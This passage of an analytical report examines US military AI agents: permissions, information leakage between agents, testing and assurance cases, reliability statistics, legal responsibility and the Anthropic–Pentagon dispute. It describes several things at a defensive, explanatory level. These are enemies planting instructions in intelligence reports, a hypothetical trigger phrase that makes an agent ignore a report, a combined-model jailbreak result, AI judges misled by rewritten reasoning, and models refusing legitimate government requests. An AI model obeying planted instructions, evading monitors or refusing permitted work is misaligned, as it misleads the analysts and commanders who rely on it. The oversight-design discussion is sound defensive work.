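AI would not have to classify information very well to improve on the current system. An Air Force notice in August described outdated guidance, high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security told DefenseScoop that automation could help with such problems and that most of the information is probably not very sensitive. But he warned that AI could also misclassify information faster. If it mislabelled one page in 1,000 of that backlog, 140,000 pages would be wrong.

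Under Feinberg's memo, ACME would serve as the "single, digital authoritative reference" for all the department's original classification decisions. ACME might only record what officials decide, or it might propose decisions that officials accept with a click. The rules for the pilot should specify which. They should also require a designated official to sign any decision to lower a classification, since disclosure is hard to reverse.

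### An agent that drafts a daily intelligence summary

Suppose a headquarters wants an agent to draft its daily intelligence summary. Every night the agent will read about 400 reports on a Secret network and write two pages for the duty analyst, who checks them before the morning briefing. This task is neither low-risk nor non-sensitive. The headquarters should therefore start with a version that reads only public news on an unclassified network, and move to Secret reports once that version has worked well. These limits would then be reasonable:

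| | The agent may | It may not |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Open reports on its region, and yesterday's approved summary | Open personnel files, email or reports on other regions |
| Write | Save drafts in one folder | Change a source report, an approved summary or a log |
| Send | Tell the duty analyst that a draft is ready | Contact anyone else or reach another network |
| Remember | Keep the format and the list of approved sources | Keep the contents of reports after the run ends |

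The agent gets its own account, and the network enforces the limits. If an enemy has planted instructions in one of the 400 reports, the agent may write a misleading summary, but it cannot send the other 399 anywhere. Its short memory also keeps text planted one night from affecting the next night's draft.

The duty analyst approves each summary before it goes out. The head of the intelligence section approves any new source or recipient and any change to the agent's instructions, and the security officer must approve any connection to another network. Nobody needs to approve deletions, because the agent can't delete anything.

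The log records the model version, every search, draft and refused request, every report the agent opened or skipped, and the name of whoever approved the result. The analyst can use it to check a sample of the reports the agent left out. The security officer reads the refused requests every week.

Anyone on duty can pause the agent, and a system administrator can cancel its credentials, which cuts off its access even if it ignores an order to stop. Only the head of the section can restart it. The analysts should also write the summary themselves once a week. Otherwise, a tired analyst at five in the morning may leave a faulty agent running because nobody can finish the summary by seven without it.

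### How harmless permissions add up

Even with these limits, information can end up in the wrong place. Suppose the headquarters has a second agent that prepares the agenda for the morning briefing. It can read the drafts folder to see what the summary covers, and it can post the agenda on a network that the headquarters shares with allies. Each permission is reasonable. One night the first agent gives a section the heading "Intercepted call: convoy delayed until Thursday". The second agent copies the heading into the agenda, and allied officers who are not cleared for intercepted calls can now read it, even though both agents stayed within their permissions.

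An agent that can read from six places and write to four has only ten permissions, but information can take 24 routes through it. A second agent that reads what the first one writes adds more routes. A security officer who reviews permissions one at a time will probably miss these routes.

Computer security specialists have had a rule for this since the 1970s, often called "no write down". A program that has read Secret material may write only to places protected at the Secret level or higher. The rule would have to apply to each agent the information reaches, so the agenda agent would come under it as soon as it opened the drafts folder. It would also have to cover memory, or an agent could learn something from a Secret report on Monday and repeat it in an unclassified document on Tuesday.

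The search system needs a similar check. Most government AI tools find relevant documents and give them to a general-purpose model, according to Ron Wilcom of the contractor Clarity Business Solutions. If the search does not strictly enforce classification levels, it can retrieve a document the analyst is not cleared to see. GovCon Wire reports that Wilcom recommends a single index that filters results by attributes, because separate stores for each level would lose context. His company works in this field, but his advice is consistent with the agencies' call to check every request.

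Under "no write down," everything the agent writes after opening one Secret report becomes Secret, even a weather forecast. This adds to the over-classification that Feinberg wants to reduce, and allies may wait longer for information they need. A person therefore has to be able to release selected passages to a lower classification level, one of the cases where human approval is worth the time.

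The rule also fails when no single source is secret. Suppose the agent produces an unclassified version of the summary for the whole headquarters, using only unclassified files. One file shows a large fuel order, another shows cancelled leave and a third shows a booking at a port. Every label is correct and the agent has moved nothing to a lower classification level, but together these details reveal that the unit will sail on the 14th. Wallin raised the same concern about the classification pilot, that an adversary can piece together sensitive information from declassified fragments.

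The reviewer therefore has to judge what the whole summary reveals and cannot rely on the labels of its sources. The headquarters could also stop the agent from reading leave records and port bookings in the same run, since a daily summary of enemy activity rarely needs either.

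## Testing agents before and after they are fielded

An agent that drafts intelligence summaries may leave out a crucial report, and permissions can't prevent that, though they can keep the agent from sending secrets to the wrong network. The headquarters has to test the agent to find out how often this happens, then judge what the results show, given that the agent may change with use and the enemy may be planting false reports.

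### What an assurance case has to show

Testers set out this reasoning in an *assurance case*, which consists of a claim about what must be true for the system to be acceptable, evidence from what testers observed, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. The Pentagon's developmental testing office describes an assurance case as a structured argument that a system is "sufficiently trustworthy" for a specific range of uses, according to *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026).

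Suppose the claim is that the agent will include every report of an enemy unit moving towards the border. Analysts run the agent on reports from 200 past nights and find that it missed none. The argument must also include reasons to expect the coming nights to be like those 200. If the supplier has since replaced the model, or the enemy has started moving in civilian trucks, the evidence is still accurate but no longer supports the claim.

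Richard and colleagues think the argument is the weak part of the case for agents. A programme can run every required test and file every result without anyone asking whether the tests resemble the job. They also separate testing and evaluation from the decision to field a system, which someone outside the test organisation usually makes. A commander may have good reason to field a poorly tested agent in an emergency, but the record should then show that the commander accepted a risk, not that the agent passed.

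The American services don't agree on how much evidence is enough. Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, explains that each service's test authority sets its own sample sizes, statistical methods and adversarial tests. If the Air Force certified an AI tool for monitoring aircraft engines and the Navy wanted to adapt it for ship turbines, the Navy wouldn't even have to read the Air Force's case. The standard testing methods that Trump ordered for October could fix this, if they specify how much evidence each level of risk requires.

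### Eight assumptions that agents weaken

Richard and colleagues examined 26 documents, mostly from American, British and NATO organisations, and extracted 240 testing practices. They then worked out what each practice assumes about the system under test and found eight assumptions, all of which agents weaken.

| Group | What testers assume | What an agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying | They can sort behaviour into classes and test a sample of each | Put together actions nobody listed |
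| Specifying | They know what inputs the system will receive | Choose its own sources as it works |
| Specifying | The set of connected systems stays fixed | Gain tools or further agents after approval |
| Stability | Repeated trials measure one stable process | Take a different path each time |
| Stability | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Change through its memory alone |
| Stability | The objective stays the same | Reorder its own priorities |
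| Combination | Tests of the parts predict the whole | Pass unpredictable text to other agents |
| Supervision | A person can follow the system and stop it | Act too fast, or too obscurely, for that |

One scenario illustrates the problem of specifying behaviour. An agent that assigns units to tasks proposes moving a maintenance unit from one support area to another. It also proposes moving the unit that is screening the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A standard method would put both proposals in the class "reassign one unit" and test one example. If testers picked the maintenance unit, they would learn nothing about whether the agent might expose the main force. Sorting proposals by their consequences and by who has the authority to order them would help.

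To illustrate stability, the paper describes an agent that maintains a picture of the ships around a naval task group. The agent carries both observations and its own inferences from one watch to the next. If it infers at two in the morning that a radar contact is a fishing boat, the officer who takes over at eight sees "fishing boat" and can't tell whether anyone saw one. Nobody has changed the software, so the Navy's records show the same system that passed its tests. Wiping the memory at each change of watch would restore the tested system but remove the reason for having the agent.

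The combination problem arises when a planning agent assigns supply, strikes and intelligence collection to three other agents. Each returns a plan that is sound on its own, but the plans assume different timetables and positions for the same forces. Testing each agent separately would not reveal the conflict. Staff officers used to find such conflicts by talking to one another, but the planning agent has replaced those conversations.

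Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker got harmful output 43% of the time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. Testers therefore need to test the whole system, which is harder than testing its parts. For seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effects were smaller than the normal variation between runs, so testers who do only a few runs could easily mistake luck for an improvement.

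The paper's main weakness is that it reports no tests of its own. It infers the problems from how agents and testing methods work, and classified programmes may already have solved some of them. Armed forces also manage to certify human staffs through exercises, even though those staffs learn, change their minds and misunderstand one another. But people have had much longer to learn how staff officers fail than how agents do.

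### What the arithmetic supports

Suppose an agent completes each step of a task correctly 99% of the time, the steps are independent and any mistake ruins the result. Its chance of completing *n* steps is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times, or 0.99ⁿ. These figures are illustrative:

| Reliability per step | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% |

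A small improvement per step therefore matters a lot on a long task. But an agent that notices a failed search and repeats it will do better than the formula predicts. An agent may also do worse than short tests suggest, because models become less reliable as the text they have to keep track of grows. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, warn against multiplying the reliabilities of separate agents without evidence that they fail independently, since agents built on the same model often fail together.

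Testers can avoid the formula by running whole tasks and counting failures. If an agent failed one task in 100, the chance of it completing 300 tasks without a failure would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 trials without a failure let testers claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. A single failure would raise that limit to about 1.6%. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Even a 1% rate may be too high, since an agent that does 1,000 tasks a day could fail ten times a day.

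This reasoning holds only if every trial tests the same system under the same conditions, and both stay the same in service. An agent with lasting memory does not meet this requirement. By its 300th trial, it has 299 earlier tasks to draw on, so testers have in effect tried 300 slightly different agents once each. If they reset the memory before each trial, the results are consistent, but they apply to a different agent from the one that people will use.

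According to Pan and colleagues, test evidence applies only to the exact configuration measured, so after a change of model, prompt or tool, testers must repeat the tests of whatever the change affects. Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of release. An agent that writes a nightly summary would complete only 30 live runs in that time, and 30 runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 10%. The headquarters could instead test the agent on data from hundreds of past nights in a single day, if it had prepared the data in advance. Few offices are ready to work at that speed, and Courtney reports that the services routinely take three to six months or longer to authorise software.

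The strongest objection to this argument is that an adversary can cause failures that random trials miss. Suppose a certain phrase makes the agent ignore the rest of a report, and no ordinary report contains it. The agent could pass 300 trials, or 3,000, without encountering the phrase. An enemy who discovers it can put it in a report every night, and the failure rate goes from almost nothing to 100%. Random trials measure only ordinary mistakes, so the headquarters also needs people who try to fool the agent. If they find no way to do it, that is much weaker evidence than passing random trials, because it depends on how skilled they are and how long they tried.

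An agent's average success rate also doesn't show how much its behavior varies between runs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports that agents tend to choose similar kinds of action on each run but take them in different orders. Order can matter in military work, as when an agent has to warn friendly units before it changes a radio frequency. The paper also found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had improved less in reliability than in accuracy.

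### Correcting errors along the way

The figure of 37% for a 100-step task assumes that nobody catches a mistake. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a system that catches most of them by voting. It asks a model for the same step repeatedly until one answer is ahead of every other by *k* votes. If the model is right with probability *p*, and in the worst case all its wrong answers agree, the chance that the right answer wins is

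pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

If *p* is 99% and the winning answer must lead by two votes, each step becomes about 99.99% reliable. This raises the chance of completing 100 steps from 37% to about 99% and takes roughly twice as much computation.

The researchers tried this on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes just over a million moves. Their system made every move correctly, using fairly small models. It asked the model for one move per call and threw away badly formatted answers because these often came with bad reasoning.

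Voting works less well when the model has a systematic weakness. If it gets a step right only 40% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of a correct answer to about 23%. Each move in the puzzle also has one correct answer that the model can work out from information it already has, but it can't work out in the same way whether a building is a barracks or a school. A hundred votes based on the same outdated database entry will all be wrong, so for such a step a command needs a new source of information, such as a recent image.

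Splitting a task into steps can also introduce new mistakes. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, had three models solve 1,300 arithmetic problems, either in one go or step by step as agents. On the longest problems, with 30 operations, the agents were 18 to 35 percentage points more accurate. On short problems they did no better and sometimes worse. As an agent, one model made 126 mathematical mistakes instead of 341, but it failed to finish or broke the required format 90 times instead of 11. A command should therefore test the agent against a simpler tool before assuming the agent is better.

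### Whether language models must fail at complex tasks

When the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a project to offer commanders targeting options, Defense One quoted a more basic objection from Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP. He had argued that agents can be given tasks too complex for any current language model. If he is right, no amount of testing or voting will make an agent dependable on those tasks.

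Sikka and Sikka (2025) base their argument in *Hallucination Stations* on the fact that a language model performs a fixed amount of computation on an input of a given length, however hard the task is. One small model, for example, used about 109 billion operations on every 17-token input (a token is a word or part of one). Some tasks need more operations than the model performs. Sikka and Sikka conclude that the model will "unavoidably hallucinate" on such tasks. They add that one agent can't reliably check another's work on them, because checking may be just as hard.

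The premise is right for a single pass through the model, but a model that writes a long answer makes many passes. Each token adds billions of operations, and the model can use what it has already written as working notes. Today's language models are built on a type of network called a transformer. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) proves that if the number of intermediate steps can grow as a polynomial in the length of the input, such as its square or cube, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time. These include many of the tasks on the Sikkas' list, such as matrix multiplication. With unlimited steps, transformers can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

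A model working alone is still limited. Qiao and colleagues prove that a single fixed transformer with finite numerical precision can't do arithmetic on inputs of every length, however many intermediate steps it writes, because rounding errors eventually make it lose track of where things are. Many earlier proofs avoided this limit by letting the model change with the length of the input. The same paper proves that an agent built from such models, with a memory, a few simple tools and a loop, doesn't have this limit and can carry out any computation a Turing machine can.

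Sikka and Sikka anticipated part of this reply. They doubted that reasoning models escape the limit, because the computation in each step is still bounded and the models can't write enough steps. The first reason doesn't work, since many small steps can add up to a large computation. The second is a fair practical point, but the limit then depends on the time and computing power available, not on a theorem about language models.

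The objection is even weaker if agents can use tools. According to the paper, finding the shortest route through 20 cities is an example of a task too hard to check, because it means comparing about 10¹⁷ routes. But an exact method from the 1960s needs only about 400 million basic operations, so an agent that can write and run a short program could check the answer on a laptop. Some larger routing problems are too hard for any computer to solve exactly, so agents and human planners alike have to accept a good route without proof that it is the best.

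Evidence from actual models also increasingly counts against the argument. Sikka and Sikka cited research in which reasoning models' accuracy collapsed on longer versions of the Tower of Hanoi. A few months later, the voting system solved a version with a million moves. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) offers a better explanation for the collapse: small random errors accumulated until one ruined the answer. In the robotics tests that Nichols cited, a model managed the long task and failed the very short one, which is the opposite of what should have happened if computational complexity were the main obstacle.

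Sikka has since conceded most of the point. Landymore reports in *Double Agent* that he told Wired "you can build components around LLMs that overcome those limitations". The argument is still useful for designing agents. An agent that has to compare 500 supply routes should run a tested program and keep a record of it, instead of answering from the model alone.

The proofs that agents can compute anything show that a suitable agent is possible, but not that anyone has built it. A particular agent can have all the computing power it needs and still get a job wrong, for example by accepting a forged report as genuine.

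### Claims that testing can support

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record can't support a broad claim such as "this system is reliable in command and control". They think testers could support narrower claims as the methods mature:

| Narrower claim | How testers could support it | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is dependable in one role, under stated conditions | Describe the role and conditions in writing, then sample scenarios from them | An enemy will try to create conditions outside the description |
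| Testers can recognise a bad plan even when the result looks fine | Review each step and tool call, as well as the answer | Reviewing steps is slow, and AI reviewers make mistakes |
| Certain dangerous actions can't go ahead unchecked | Have software test each proposed action against a fixed rule | Many orders are too vague to turn into a rule |
| Results vary between runs only within a stated range | Repeat the task with the same model, tools and starting memory | A good average can hide a few terrible runs |

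The method for the first claim comes from self-driving cars, whose makers specify the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may drive itself. War is harder to describe in advance, but a unit can write down that an agent may propose moves for supply trucks in the unit's rear area but not for combat units. The narrow claim then also limits how the agent can be used, because the approval no longer covers the agent if it starts advising on combat units.

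Reviewing an agent's steps takes so much time that testers will want AI to do it, but they should be cautious. In one experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, rewriting an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions increased AI judges' false positives by up to 90%. An enemy who could influence that reasoning might get the judge to approve a bad plan. AI judges are better for choosing which runs a person should examine than for certifying that an agent is safe.

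Groups of agents need separate claims, because agents that are safe individually may not be safe together. Testers can insert a known mistake where one agent hands work to another, and see whether the next agent catches it, ignores it or makes it worse. They should repeat the test whenever an agent is added. Buying models from more than one supplier also reduces the chance that every agent fails in the same way at the same time.

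The claim about dangerous actions is probably the most useful of these to a commander, because it doesn't depend on predicting what the agent will do. A rule that blocks any order to a unit outside the commander's authority works the same way after a model update, as long as every order still has to pass through it. Claims about the quality of advice need much more evidence and go out of date sooner.

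### Approval with an expiry date

Some evidence can only come from real use, since no test can reproduce six months of accumulated memory or an enemy's reaction to the agent. Richard and colleagues therefore treat approval as a continuing decision, with conditions under which it expires and a named owner for each remaining uncertainty. For the nightly summary agent, the terms might be:

| Event | What happens before anyone relies on the agent again | Who decides |
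|---|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the model | Analysts rerun the archived nights and compare the results | Head of the intelligence section |
| Someone adds a source, a tool or another agent | Testers try the whole arrangement with the new part | Head of the section, with the security officer |
| The agent skips far more reports than it did in testing | The duty analyst pauses it and finds out why | Head of the section |
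| Ninety days pass | Testers repeat a sample, with new attempts at deception | Head of the section |

Agents need retesting both on set dates and after specified events, because an agent can deteriorate the day after a scheduled test, and gradual changes may never trigger an event-based one.

A headquarters can detect gradual change in an agent by keeping a frozen copy with the memory it had when it passed its tests. It occasionally gives the same recent reports to the frozen copy and the agent in use. If their summaries increasingly differ, the memory added since testing is affecting the work, and a person can judge whether the agent has learned something useful or picked up a mistake. The copy needs to stay frozen because a monitor that keeps updating its baseline may miss a slow decline.

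If a vessel labelled "fishing boat" turns out to be laying mines, someone has to correct the label, the plans based on it and any copies that other agents hold. An agent may keep the old label alongside the new one and later act on the wrong one. The approval should specify how quickly a correction has to reach everything that relied on the mistake, and testers should practise making corrections with a false entry that they can safely remove.

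Monitoring also has to count successes. Five failures in 50 tasks would be alarming, while five in 5,000 might be acceptable, but an incident log that omits the number of tasks would look the same in both cases. Pan and colleagues would record how much the agent is used and the severity and cause of each failure, then compare failure rates before and after every repair. They also want tool calls and outgoing messages to go through a check that the agent can't switch off, so that harmful actions can be stopped and not just counted in a monthly report.

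Medical regulators let a manufacturer get advance approval for a limited set of changes and the tests that must accompany them. A command could reconcile expiry with frequent updates in the same way, agreeing beforehand that a new model may go into service if it passes tests on 300 archived tasks and a set of known tricks, and that the old model stays available in case it doesn't. This would fit Hegseth's 30 days much better than starting a new approval for each update.

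Nobody yet knows how much change in an agent's behaviour should trigger a retest, and Richard and colleagues list this among the primary unresolved issues. A low threshold would pause good agents so often that staff would learn to ignore the alarms, while a high one would leave bad agents running. Units will have to start with a guess and adjust it as they compare alarms with real failures.

The number of agents is the other obstacle. A Pentagon intelligence security official told Defense One that tracking every agent's performance was a major challenge, and the outlet reported that governing all of them would be nearly impossible. That would be true if every agent needed an assurance case, even those that format travel claims. Courtney recommends certification in tiers. Simple office agents could have only a standard expiry date, which would free testers to work on the agents that affect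 intelligence judgments, networks or targets.

### What the published military results can support

Published results on military systems are sparse and rarely report the exact version tested, the conditions, the number of independent trials and the failures, all of which an assurance case needs. Army Cyber Command has described what its agents do and how it qualifies them, but the public accounts give no failure rates. *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025) compares ways of organising a staff around agents in scenarios of a Chinese campaign against Taiwan, and favours a design in which people and agents continually revise plans together. The comparison is a reason to try that design, but it doesn't measure how often a fielded agent fails.

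The Air Force's battle-management experiments come closer because they compared software with human crews and counted errors. But the samples were small for this purpose, since two companies produced thousands of options for only about 20 problems. Options for the same problem share the same data and can share the same mistake, so it is safer to count them as 20 trials. Even 20 perfect solutions would only have shown that the software's failure rate was below about 14%.

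Classified results may be much better. Agencies could still publish the number of trials, the number of failures and the date the approval expires without revealing what the agent does. The Department of War has promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" for Agent Network, and those three details would give Congress a way to check whether the testing is rigorous.

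## Settling who can set and enforce the limits: commanders, suppliers and Congress

Tests may show that an agent misses one important report in fifty, but somebody still has to decide whether that is good enough and take responsibility for the consequences. The commander who uses the agent, the company that built its model and Congress can each set limits on it. In 2026 the Pentagon and one of its suppliers, Anthropic, went to court after disagreeing about how much a supplier can limit.

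### What it takes to hold a commander responsible

A Pentagon official told NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests "with the human operator and the chain of command", not with the software. That is a reasonable starting point, since no court can punish software. But a chain of command contains many people, and the statement doesn't specify which of them is responsible or what they must have done wrong to be held responsible.

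Under the international law doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are criminally responsible for war crimes by their subordinates if they had effective control over them, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine fits AI agents badly because it requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, and an agent can't commit one. An officer who approves a strike because an agent mislabelled a building may not have committed one either, since war crimes generally require more than an honest mistake.

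Commanders' own duties are a better fit. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target before striking it. Janina Dill, an Oxford specialist in international law, applied this to the school in Minab that American forces reportedly mistook for part of a naval base. She said that even if they believed this, they had to take all feasible measures to check, according to *Drawing the Line* (2026), a Chinese review of American military AI from Fudan University that cites the Associated Press. Armed forces can also discipline an officer for negligence without proving a war crime. Investigators would then ask whether the commander knew the agent's limits, had a real chance to check its work and had the power to stop it.

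At Minab, those questions apply to the officers who bypassed the alerts about old intelligence as well as to the person who approved the strike. The case against the officers may be stronger because they knew they were skipping a check. A rule that makes only the approver answerable would not cover them.

Whether a commander "should have known" depends partly on what other units have reported. If an agent has mislabelled six buildings elsewhere and nobody recorded it, the next commander can honestly say they had no reason to doubt the agent. Once a warning about those errors reaches the commander, ignoring it looks like negligence. Incident reports therefore help establish responsibility, which also gives units a reason not to file them.

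Fudan University lists many of the facts an investigation would need. The records that could establish them would probably be spread across several organisations:

| Question for the investigator | Record that would answer it | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| Was the information about the target out of date? | The date and source of each entry the agent used | Intelligence agency |
| Did the agent's ranking change what the commander saw? | The full list of possible targets, before and after ranking | Contractor that runs the command software |
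| Did the commander know how uncertain the system was? | A copy of the screen at the moment of approval | Headquarters |
| Did anyone review the target properly? | Time spent, sources opened and options rejected | Headquarters |
| Had someone changed the safety settings? | A register of changes, with names | Contractor or system administrator |
| Was the model at fault? | The exact version, kept so that investigators can rerun it | Supplier or cloud company |

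Companies may hold half of these records, so contracts should require them to keep the records for a fixed period and hand them over to investigators. Without the records, nobody can disprove a headquarters' claim that the software was at fault or a contractor's claim that the data was.

### What "any lawful use" means

An "any lawful use" term lets the Pentagon use a company's AI for anything the law permits, even if the company's usual policy forbids it. Hegseth's January memo required the term in every contract for AI services. The practical case for it is strong, because a headquarters that uses models from four companies would otherwise have to check four usage policies, any of which might change, before planning an operation.

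The term limits the Pentagon only as much as the law does, and the law sets few specific limits in the two areas that caused the dispute. The law of war applies to autonomous weapons, but the detailed American limits are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon wrote and can amend or waive.

The Defense Intelligence Agency has bought smartphone location data from commercial sources, according to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report from the Brennan Center for Justice, which campaigns on civil liberties. Toh and Ayoub argue that constitutional and statutory protections, including warrant requirements, should cover much of the information about Americans that the military buys. An AI agent could combine millions of such records into profiles of individuals, which would once have taken more analysts than any agency had. Each purchase and search might be lawful even though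 Congress never considered their combined effect.

### The dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The company's policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon accepted those terms at first, and while they were in force it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin described these facts as largely undisputed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

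In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction. Anthropic dropped most but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

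Hegseth saw the restrictions as an attempt to gain "veto power" over military operations. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, gave the most concrete example when he said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If that was the offer, his objection was fair, because a commander facing incoming missiles can't wait for a company's approval. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The record doesn't show what the executive's concern was, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company didn't object to that use.

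On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". He threatened to either designate the company a supply chain risk if it refused or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. As Lin noted, the designation would treat Anthropic as a danger to national security, while using the Act would treat it as essential.

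Anthropic refused, and the government took four steps:

- On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out.
- Hegseth announced the same day that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.
- In early March, he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws.
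- On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

Congress passed the older of the two laws because it feared that adversaries would sabotage military technology. The government didn't always act as if it feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation under that law, Michael emailed Amodei about contract language and wrote that they were "very close". In April, according to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Anthropic's newer Mythos model.

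### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in both San Francisco and Washington on 9 March because Hegseth had used two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Lin blocked the government's measures later that month and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it in public.

Lin also found that Anthropic lacked the control the Pentagon had said it feared. Once a Claude model is running on the Pentagon's systems, the company can't see what people ask the model, alter it or shut it down. The model changes only when a new version completely replaces it, and the Pentagon and its cloud companies test that version first. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and its case depended on whether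 it could trust the company.

The appeals court in Washington, however, upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing authorised work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) reports that he also raised the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, had called the Pentagon's decision "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May and said she saw no evidence of malice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

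The courts were partly considering different dangers. Lin's technical findings concern what Anthropic can do after it delivers a model, while the majority in Washington worried about what the company might build into it beforehand. That worry has some basis, because nobody can fully inspect a large model, so tests can't rule out a hidden change. A model can also refuse useful work without anyone meaning harm. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners began fixing the problem.

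But every supplier's model could have these problems. A headquarters should test even a trusted supplier's model for refusals on the tasks the model will do, and keep a second company's model ready in case the first one fails. Excluding Anthropic protects the Pentagon only from problems with Anthropic's models, and the case for excluding it depends on whether the company is unusually likely to sabotage its own product. Lin found no evidence that it was. The majority in Washington thought weighing such risks was Hegseth's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

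Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar it from defence work, but did not let the Pentagon stop its contractors from doing other business with Anthropic. Lin's ruling also blocked the government-wide ban.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Three cases aren't much to base a forecast on, but they show that the September ruling may not be final.

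### Google's terms

Google reached an agreement with the Pentagon in April to supply AI for classified work. The contract is secret. This account comes from a Fudan University summary of a Reuters report, which relied on The Information, a technology news site, so the contract's exact wording is uncertain.

| | Anthropic's position | Google's agreement, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | Most military and intelligence uses | "Any lawful government purpose" |
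| Mass surveillance of Americans | Prohibited | The AI should not be used for it |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | The AI should not be used in them without appropriate human supervision and control |
| Say over operations | Amodei claimed none, but Michael said the company wanted to approve exceptions | No veto over lawful decisions |

Google's terms cover the same two subjects but commit the Pentagon to much less. The weapons term resembles the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" in Directive 3000.09 and is just as vague, so a weapon that passed the Pentagon's own review would probably satisfy it. If the Pentagon decided that a use was lawful, Google could object but not stop it.

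Anthropic's position was less strict in practice than it looks. Its restrictions existed only in its contract, because it had no technical means to enforce them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. On a classified network, either company would probably learn of a forbidden use only if someone told it. The main difference is that Anthropic could then have complained that the Pentagon had broken its contract.

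### The bar on switching models off

In June, Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 addressed the fear that a supplier might interfere with a system in use. According to Crowell & Moring, it directs agencies to write contracts ensuring that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" the AI that agencies rely on. It also directs agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

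The bar makes sense for an agent in combat. If the agent depends on its supplier's servers, the supplier or anyone who broke into those servers could cut it off mid-operation.

But suppliers also use that kind of control to fix dangerous faults. Suppose a company discovers that a certain phrase in a report makes its agent ignore the rest of the report. With an ordinary commercial product, the company could patch or withdraw the model the same day. Under NSPM-11, it could only warn the Pentagon and wait for it to act. Contracts that include this restriction should therefore require the supplier to report serious faults immediately, and should name an official who can pause the agent when a warning arrives.

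It is also unclear whether the bar covers refusals that a company trains into a model before delivery. If these count as a way to "prevent use", a supplier might have to remove them all, including a refusal to help with a plainly unlawful order. The Pentagon could settle this by listing the refusals it accepts and testing for them before it fields the model.

### Whether a supplier may say no

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with Trump, argues for leaving these decisions to the government. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but says it can't reasonably expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping a "private veto" over lawful operations. In his view, the people who decide how a country fights should be accountable to its citizens.

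This is a serious argument. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and a company's stated concern for safety might hide a commercial or political motive. If the few companies that make the best models all adopted the same restriction, it would work much like a law that nobody had voted for.

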